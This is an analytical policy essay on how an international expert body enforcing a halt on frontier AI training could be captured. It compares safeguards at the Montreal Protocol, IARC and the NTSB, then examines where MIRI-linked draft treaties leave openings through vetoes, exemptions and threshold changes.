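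The Montreal Protocol limited each rich country's methyl bromide to 30% of its 1991 level in 2003 and 2004, and banned it from 2005 except for critical uses. The United States asked for exemptions worth 39% for 2005, more than its limit for the year before. Governments could not agree at their regular meeting in Nairobi in November 2003, so they held an extra one in Montreal the following March. They gave the United States 35%, with new production limited to 30% and the rest to come from existing stocks. American companies could therefore make or import as much in the first year of the ban as in the year before it.

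Several conditions that had helped the CFC phaseout were missing for methyl bromide. Pests and soils differ from farm to farm, so a trial in Spain did little to show whether a Florida grower could manage without the gas. Much of the evidence came from the growers who wanted the exemptions. They had no better product to sell, and a federal agency collected their applications and a powerful government backed them. This is close to the pattern Stone found at the IMF.

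In November 2004 the treaty's members changed the methyl bromide committee's procedures, requiring it to use standard assumptions, explain its recommendations more fully and disclose more about its members' interests. Each exemption lasted one year, and the amounts were public. The American allowance fell every year after 2005, to about a quarter of the 1991 level in 2007 and under 1% in 2016, the country's last year with an exemption. In total, the United States was allowed roughly 42,000 tonnes, a little more than a year and a half of use at the 1991 rate.

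It is hard to say how much of that decline the rules caused. Growers learned to use other fumigants, and having to apply every year probably discouraged some of them. Brian Gareau, a sociologist who wrote a 2013 book on the dispute, sees the dispute as a point where the treaty shifted from precaution to protecting profits. The phase-out finished 12 years late, and the delay mainly benefited one country.

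The Natural Resources Defense Council sued to hold the US government to limits the treaty's members had later agreed on. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that those decisions were not law that American judges could enforce. An expert body's decisions on exemptions could also be unenforceable in national courts unless each member state's own law made them binding.

The greatest weakness of this approach for a halt on AI training is that it suits a substance people use up. A bad methyl bromide exemption does a year's damage and then lapses. If the expert body wrongly exempted one training run, the developer would still have the trained model when the permission expired. An exemption for training would therefore need a much higher standard of proof at the start and conditions on what happens to the weights afterwards.

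### The cancer agency and glyphosate

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of WHO, had already faced the tobacco companies over passive smoking. It convenes working groups of scientists to judge whether a substance can cause cancer. Scientists with a relevant conflict of interest can attend as "invited specialists" and answer questions, but cannot draft the evaluation or vote on it. Companies can send observers, but they cannot vote either. IARC tightened these rules in the mid-2000s after critics, including its former director Lorenzo Tomatis, complained that scientists close to industry had gained too much influence.

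In March 2015, 17 scientists from 11 countries, convened by the International Agency for Research on Cancer, classified glyphosate, the weedkiller in Monsanto's Roundup, as probably carcinogenic to humans. An internal Monsanto plan from the month before, made public in later lawsuits, included a section on how to "orchestrate outcry" over the coming decision. Industry groups campaigned against the agency, and Republican members of Congress questioned its American funding. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, agreed in 2020 to pay around $10 billion to settle claims from people who blamed Roundup for their cancer.

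IARC kept both its classification of glyphosate and its rule on conflicts of interest. Monsanto's plan is fairly good evidence that the rule had some effect, because much of the plan concerned how to respond after the experts had decided. Monsanto had an observer at the meeting, but he could not vote. Still, nobody can know how a working group that included industry scientists would have voted, and two or three of them might not have changed a majority.

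IARC's survival of the campaign against it does not mean that it was right about glyphosate. The European Food Safety Authority and the US Environmental Protection Agency both concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people. They disagreed with IARC partly because IARC asks whether a substance can cause cancer at some dose, while regulators also consider how much of it people are exposed to. The regulators also used unpublished studies from manufacturers, whereas IARC uses only studies that the public can read.

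The rule on published evidence kept relevant data out of this review. The working group's chairman, Aaron Blair, knew of unpublished results from a large study of American farmers and other pesticide users, and he later testified that they would have made the finding less likely. A 2017 update of that study, covering about 54,000 people, found no overall link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, the cancer at the centre of the lawsuits. The published record was also flawed. In late 2025 a journal retracted an influential review from 2000 that had found glyphosate safe, partly because Monsanto staff appeared to have helped write it without credit. An expert body on AI could not copy the published-only rule, since the developer would hold most of the information the body needed about a new model.

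Voting rules also don't cover people who are paid later. Christopher Portier, an invited specialist at the 2015 meeting, had no vote because he worked part-time for an environmental group. Soon after the meeting he began working for law firms suing Monsanto and earned at least $160,000 from them. He said the money did not affect his views. A cooling-off period that covered only jobs in the chemical industry would not have applied to him, so a rule for AI experts should also cover work for opponents of the developers.

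### Keeping the manufacturer out of the analysis

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but has no power to regulate. Congress created it inside the Department of Transportation in 1967 and made it fully separate in 1975, because investigators may have to criticise the department's agencies, including the Federal Aviation Administration. Its five members serve five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party.

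The US National Transportation Safety Board has a few hundred staff, who cannot know every aircraft in detail, so it names manufacturers, airlines and unions as parties to an investigation. Their engineers help collect and interpret the wreckage, flight data and design records. Lawyers and insurers cannot take part. When the fact-finding ends, the parties can submit their own theories of the crash, but the board's staff write the analysis alone and its members vote on the probable cause.

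The National Transportation Safety Board needed Boeing's engineers to understand the 737's rudder system when it investigated the September 1994 crash of a USAir 737 near Pittsburgh, which killed all 132 people on board. Boeing argued that a startled pilot had probably pushed the wrong pedal. In 1999, after four and a half years, the board concluded that a valve had most likely jammed and moved the rudder opposite to the pilot's command. The FAA later ordered a redesign across the whole 737 fleet.

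The board also enforces the limits on parties to its investigations. In 2024, while it was investigating how a panel had come off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, a Boeing executive gave reporters unpublished details and speculated about the cause. The board cut off Boeing's access to the information it was gathering and reported the matter to the Justice Department, but kept Boeing as a party because it still needed the company's help.

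The contrast with the FAA's handling of the original MAX is the best evidence for the rule. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the analysis as well as supply the facts, and it missed how dangerous the flight software had become. Crash investigators also needed Boeing's knowledge, but they had wreckage and recordings that the company could not change, while a certifier has to predict what might go wrong. An expert body deciding whether training may resume would be in the certifier's position.

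The research organisation RAND reviewed the arrangement for the board in 2000 and warned that companies facing huge damages claims had reason to steer the fact-finding. It recommended bringing in more outside experts. A manufacturer can influence an investigation by choosing which records to mention first, even if it writes none of the analysis.

The National Transportation Safety Board's independence from the FAA let it criticize the agency bluntly, but the board could not force the FAA to act. After a fire aboard an airliner in 1988, the board urged the FAA to require smoke detectors and fire extinguishing systems in a common type of cargo hold. The FAA refused because of the cost. In 1996 a fire in such a hold brought down a ValuJet flight in Florida and killed 110 people. The board named the FAA's failure to require the equipment as one of the probable causes, and the FAA ordered it in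 1998. This is a reason to have one body approve AI training and another investigate accidents, since an approving body that investigated accidents would be judging its own decisions.

The board's legal protection has since weakened. Its members had the same protection from dismissal as trade commissioners, but Trump dismissed its vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. According to *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can keep her job for now* (Associated Press, via PBS, 2026), presidents can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, apart from the Federal Reserve. The board might argue that it has too little power for that rule to apply, since it only investigates and recommends, but no such exception exists yet.

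### The bodies that did not last

Studying only the bodies that survived can make their rules look more protective than they were, because many bodies that failed may have had the same rules. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which advised American lawmakers on science from the 1970s, had a governing board with equal numbers from each party and a good reputation for neutrality. A new majority closed it in 1995 by cutting off its budget of only about $22 million a year. The Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, has much the same design as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), yet Trump has repeatedly proposed abolishing it in his budgets. The NTSB is probably safer partly because airline passengers, including nearly every member of Congress, have a stake in its work.

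Central banks are a partial exception, because the studies include countries like Argentina, where independence failed. These failures also explain why the results are so mixed. When they are included, the wording of the law matters less than how governments apply it.

Powerful states also had less at stake in some of these bodies. The United States supported the ozone treaty partly because its own companies could sell the substitutes, and it fought hard only when a group of its farmers stood to lose. IARC cannot ban anything, and the NTSB cannot ground an aircraft. Interest rates matter a great deal to governments, but a president who loses an argument over one decision can press the case again six weeks later. None of these bodies has had to tell the United States and China that their leading companies must wait. Investors also watch central banks, and can push up a government's borrowing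 costs within hours if they think the bank's independence is in danger. An AI body would lack that protection unless its members' governments and the public watched it as closely.

The ratings below reflect how well researchers have separated each safeguard's effect from other explanations, not how well it would work for AI. The rows on pollution audits in Gujarat and on US rules about the jobs officials take after leaving government come from outside the four bodies.

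| Safeguard | Route it blocks | Body that used it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal only for cause, with the member in office until a court rules | Removal before a vote | Federal Reserve | Moderate. Cook kept her seat, but by one vote and perhaps not for good |
| Legal ban on the most tempting favour | Government pressure for special treatment | Central banks in industrial countries | Moderate. Limits on lending went with lower inflation, but later studies of independence are less clear |
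| Ban on taking instructions | Orders from a government | European Central Bank | Weak. Nobody has measured its effect separately |
| Own income | Cuts to the budget | Federal Reserve | Weak. It protected the money, but building costs became a line of attack |
| Industry experts whose employers have opposing interests | Industry's hold on technical knowledge | Montreal Protocol panels | Moderate for CFCs and halons, poor for methyl bromide |
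| Exemptions that expire yearly, with public amounts | Exemptions won by one powerful state | Montreal Protocol | Moderate. The US share fell from 35% to under 1%, though better alternatives helped |
| No vote for experts with conflicts | Present money | IARC | Weak to moderate. The finding survived, but how others would have voted is unknown |
| Companies supply facts but take no part in the analysis | Control of information by the company under review | NTSB | Moderate. It held against Boeing, though crashes leave physical evidence |
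| Investigator separate from the regulator | A regulator protecting its own past decisions | NTSB | Moderate. It blamed the FAA openly but could not compel it to act |
| Evaluators assigned at random and paid from a common pool | Payment by the company under review | Gujarat's pollution auditors | Strong for pollution audits, from a randomised experiment |
| Cooling-off period | Hope of a future job | US federal agencies | Weak. The rules were mild and the measured effects small |

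## Where is a published draft agreement open to capture?

Scher and colleagues published a draft agreement in November 2025 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. The draft's fifteen articles are detailed enough to test against the safeguards that held elsewhere. They offer it as an illustration and leave much of the detail to annexes that negotiators would write later, so a missing rule may just be unfinished work. As drafted, one government would find it very hard to restart frontier training alone, but the United States and China together could do it quickly and make it look like a technical decision.

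### Who holds the power

The draft would create an Executive Council of governments and a Coalition Technical Body to do the expert work. The Council would at first include only the United States and China, and MIRI's *Summary* says it may "perhaps ultimately" have no other members. The Technical Body, under a Director-General, would track chips, test models, propose changes to the compute thresholds and grant exemptions.

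The council appoints the Director-General, sets policy, adopts the budget and approves surprise inspections. It acts only by consensus, and each member can also veto the technical body's decisions. No panel of scientists votes on whether training is safe, so anyone who wanted to steer that finding would need to influence one official instead of 15.

The two governments can end the halt without the technical body, because they can amend any article by agreeing with each other. They must send the other countries in the agreement an explanation, but those countries have no vote. Scher and colleagues name conditions for lifting the restrictions, but only in their explanation of the draft. Besides the ones on alignment research and misuse, they want a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with caution, and they suggest that leaders might add conditions on problems such as unemployment. None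 of the fifteen articles contains any of these, so the council could ignore them all without breaking a rule.

An amendment would at least be open political oversight, since everyone could see which two governments had made the choice. The routes to capture through the technical body are more worrying, because the result would carry the experts' authority.

Scher and colleagues give the United States and China so much control because no agreement would work without them. Neither government trusts the other, so each gets its own inspectors and its own copy of everything the technical body learns. A small council can also change the rules quickly as AI changes. Scher and colleagues add that requiring consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them.

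If a compute limit stays the same while training methods improve, it allows more capable models. The draft agreement bans much of the research behind those improvements, but the ban may not hold everywhere. If progress continued anyway, a government that wanted more capable models could refuse every proposal to lower the limit.

### A head who needs both governments

The Director-General serves a four-year term, renewable once. The council can recall the Director-General early, and the draft does not require it to state a cause or hold a hearing before a tribunal. Recall needs both governments, however, so the United States would need China's agreement to remove a Director-General as it removed José Bustani from the chemical weapons agency.

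Either government can end the head's service after four years by refusing reappointment, much as one government's refusal ended Seung Wha Chang's at the World Trade Organization. A head who wanted a second term would have to avoid angering either government, especially in the fourth year. Either government could also reject every successor, and the articles provide for no acting head. Nobody could propose tighter limits during a vacancy, which would suit a state that was happy to let the limits loosen by themselves. A single longer term, with the head staying until a successor arrives, would remove most of this pressure.

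Each government could put similar pressure on the technical body by withholding money. Only the two council members pay for the regular budget, and they must agree on its size and their shares. If they split it evenly, one late payment would leave the body without half of its regular income. Other countries would lose the most because they rely much more on the body, while the two powers would still have their own intelligence services.

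Developers could influence the technical body through the usual revolving door between regulators and industry. The draft allows officials to monitor where former AI researchers work, in case they continue banned research. It doesn't restrict where the technical body's staff may work after they leave, or require them to declare shares in a developer. An annex could easily add both rules.

The draft is less open to capture by a camp committed for or against the halt. A head who wanted a permanent halt could tighten the limits for thirty days, but either government could then refuse to keep the change. An opponent of the halt could become head only if both governments agreed. A camp would gain more by winning over one government, which could then block every tightening of the rules.

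### What the two inspectors and the veto can stop

The strongest protection in the draft covers individual training runs. Any run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, so training does not start if they don't respond. Either inspector can also refuse or demand changes.

The developer also has to hand over its training code and an estimate of the compute, and give the technical body supervised access to all the training data. The technical body can ask for more documents, take copies of the model during training, and run its own tests. It agrees in advance which small changes the developer may make, and the developer needs permission for any others. A rule like this might have caught Boeing's change to its flight software.

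The inspectors represent governments, though. An American inspector is unlikely to refuse an American run that Washington wants, so in practice the Chinese inspector would be the only check on it, and the reverse would hold for a Chinese run. A French or South Korean developer would need approval from two governments that both have national champions to protect. This could keep newcomers out, as in Stigler's account of regulation.

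Read literally, the draft's veto would let a developer's own government cancel a pause in training, which Scher and colleagues probably did not intend. If monitoring shows worrying behaviour, the technical body can order a pause until it judges that training may safely continue, so it also decides, on a small scale, when training resumes. But each council member can veto the technical body's decisions, including pause orders. The other government's inspector would already have approved the training, and no clause lets an inspector withdraw approval once training has begun. One sentence exempting pause orders from the veto would solve this.

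A government could also protect a secret project at home, because a surprise inspection needs the consent of both council members. The draft borrows surprise inspections from the chemical weapons treaty but reverses the default. Under that treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council's members vote to stop it. Scher and colleagues rely on the two powers' intelligence services to find hidden sites, which may work for very large data centres, but they are less sure about smaller ones.

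### Thirty days is long enough to train a model

If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of the chip clusters that governments must monitor, and the boundaries of restricted research. Each change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

The clause does not confine this power to tightening limits. The commentary suggests that Scher and colleagues had tightening in mind, since they worry about "overzealous actors" who impose needless restrictions. But a head could also raise a threshold and easily find a security reason for doing so. For example, the head could argue that a country outside the agreement was close to building a dangerous model and that the agreement's members needed a stronger one for defence.

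At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100 chips would pass the ban's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three hours. In thirty days they would reach roughly 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 260 times the threshold. Real clusters of that size lose some efficiency, and the technical body might first have to lift any restrictions it had placed on the connections between chips. Even so, a month would be long enough to train a model above the threshold, and the model would still exist after the higher limit had lapsed.

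If the head raised only the upper threshold, both inspectors would still have to approve the run. If the head raised the lower one too, the run would need no approval. The other government could try to use its general veto, but under the clause, such changes "remain in effect for thirty days", so lawyers could argue about whether a veto took effect sooner. The draft also does not stop the head from making the same change again on day 31. If the power covered only stricter limits, a mistaken use would delay developers by a month.

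### Restarting without lifting the halt

The draft lets the technical body exempt "safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology, and other activities" that the Director-General considers safe. An exempted training run can exceed the ban's threshold, and the exemption stands unless a council member vetoes it. The draft sets no maximum size or expiry date for exemptions and does not require them to be published. Yearly expiry and published amounts probably helped to shrink the methyl bromide exemptions under the Montreal Protocol.

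The phrase "safety evaluations" could cover almost any frontier model. A developer could argue that nobody can learn to control a more capable system without training one, and might sincerely believe it. If the technical body accepted this argument from four or five developers in turn, most frontier training would resume while the ban remained in force on paper. The draft also leaves unclear whether both inspectors must approve an exempted run. The rule on inspectors covers every run above 10²² FLOP, but the clause on exemptions mentions only the technical body's oversight.

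A less visible route to capture is the technical body's list of approved training methods. Runs above 10²² FLOP may use only methods on this list. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. Approving another method that good would have the same effect as raising the ban's threshold from 10²⁴ to 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, without changing any published number. The developer that invented the method would gain most, since it would know best how to use it.

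Outsiders would struggle to notice any of this. The Director-General may share detailed test results with other countries or the public if they judge that doing so may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. An ordinary bad result would rarely meet that standard. In Peltzman's model, this secrecy would help an interested party, because few of those who stood to lose would know.

### How other proposals divide the power

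MIRI's president, Nate Soares, and its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's website has *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Many of the draft's clauses match those of Scher and colleagues, but 15 governments sit on its council. Five are the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and all the countries in the treaty elect the other ten for two-year terms. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a similar ban at 10²⁴ FLOP and left the agency that would run it to later negotiations.

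| Question | Two-government council (2025) | 15-government council | Compute cap (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the head? | Both governments together | Two-thirds of the council | Left open |
| Who pays? | The council's members | Every country in the treaty, on a scale based on UN dues | Left open |
| Who can overrule the technical experts? | Either government | A council majority | Left open |
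| Who can exempt a run above the ban? | The technical body, unless either government vetoes it | The agency, with the consent of two-thirds of the council | No exemptions |
| Who can raise the threshold? | The technical body, unless either government vetoes it | The head proposes and a council majority decides | The future agency |

The larger council makes a private bargain between two powers much harder, but raising the threshold for everybody would take fewer votes than exempting one medical model. The exemption would need ten of the 15 votes, while the higher threshold would need only a majority of the members present and voting. Ten members are enough to hold a meeting, so six could approve the higher threshold. A party that lacked the votes for its own exemption might find it easier to relax the rule for the whole world.

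The larger body also treats thirty days of silence as approval for runs between the two thresholds. The agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes by giving notice, so this rule would matter only if the agency were too short of staff to reply. A large state might cause such a shortage by not paying its dues.

Miotti gives the future agency two conflicting jobs. It would research very powerful AI, and it could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that such systems could be built safely, apparently by the agency itself. Its staff would therefore judge their own work, and a favourable judgment would let them continue it. The moratorium would also start before governments had settled who funds the agency or appoints its head. They would negotiate those points already knowing which of their companies wanted to resume.

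*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes stronger regulation without a halt. National regulators would decide whether to allow training runs. A new "IAEA for AI", named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would check that each country's regulatory system was good enough. Countries without its certificate could not import the most advanced chips. A developer would then have most to gain from a lenient regulator at home, and governments would compete over certificates. The few countries that control the supply of chips would have an obvious reason to press the agency to refuse a rival's certification.

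### One run that a developer and its government both want

Suppose an American developer wants to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. The developer asks for an exemption to study the safety of more capable systems, and the US government supports the request.

| Safeguard | If only the US government wants the run | If China also agrees |
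|---|---|---|
| The head must judge the run safe | The head can refuse, but needs US consent for a second term | The head can refuse, but the two governments can recall the head |
| Council members can veto the exemption | China stops the run | Neither government objects |
| Two inspectors must approve | The Chinese inspector refuses | Both sign |
| The technical body can pause training | Training never starts | Either government can cancel the pause |
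| Another country can complain | No need | The two governments judge the complaint |

The training run cannot go ahead without China's consent, even if the Director-General has already given in. Few international bodies have given a rival such a direct way to stop the United States. The draft would also work well against a developer acting alone, because the developer would have to get past two governments that both receive all the evidence.

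China might be willing to trade, however. Under the draft, any sale of chip-making equipment between countries in the agreement needs the consent of both council members, so the United States could agree to a sale that China wanted. It could also accept a Chinese training run of the same size. Stone's theory would predict exceptions of this kind at urgent moments. Either power would lose its large chip clusters if it left the agreement and followed the rules on withdrawal, so it would give up less by making a deal inside the agreement.

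Once both governments had agreed, other countries could do little. An employee who thought the run was dangerous could tell any of them, and the draft would protect her from dismissal and cancel her confidentiality agreement. Canada, for example, could then demand an explanation from the United States, which would have to answer within five days. If Canada found the answer unsatisfactory, it could appeal to the council, where the two governments that had approved the run would decide. The draft also allows countries to use sanctions, and force as a last resort, against AI development that breaks its rules. An exempted run would break none of the limits on training, so a country that wanted to act would have to argue that the developer was building superintelligence. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100 chips would finish the run in about 12 days.

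The likelihood of such a bargain depends on what the two governments believe. Scher and colleagues assume leaders who are frightened enough of superintelligence to sign, and such leaders would not trade their consent for chip-making machines. But fear may fade after several quiet years, particularly if a new president or general secretary had no part in the negotiations. Scher and colleagues also anticipate a harder case, in which leaders come to think that a secret project elsewhere will build superintelligence anyway and consider building it first. Two governments that believed this could regard the exemption as self-defence, and no body outside the council would have the power to check whether they were right.

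On a council of 15 governments, the United States and China would need eight more votes to get the same exemption. Some of the ten elected members would probably depend on one of the two for aid, loans or chips, and the pattern Stone found at the International Monetary Fund suggests that this dependence could win some of those votes. But a deal among ten governments takes longer to arrange and is harder to keep secret than a deal between two.
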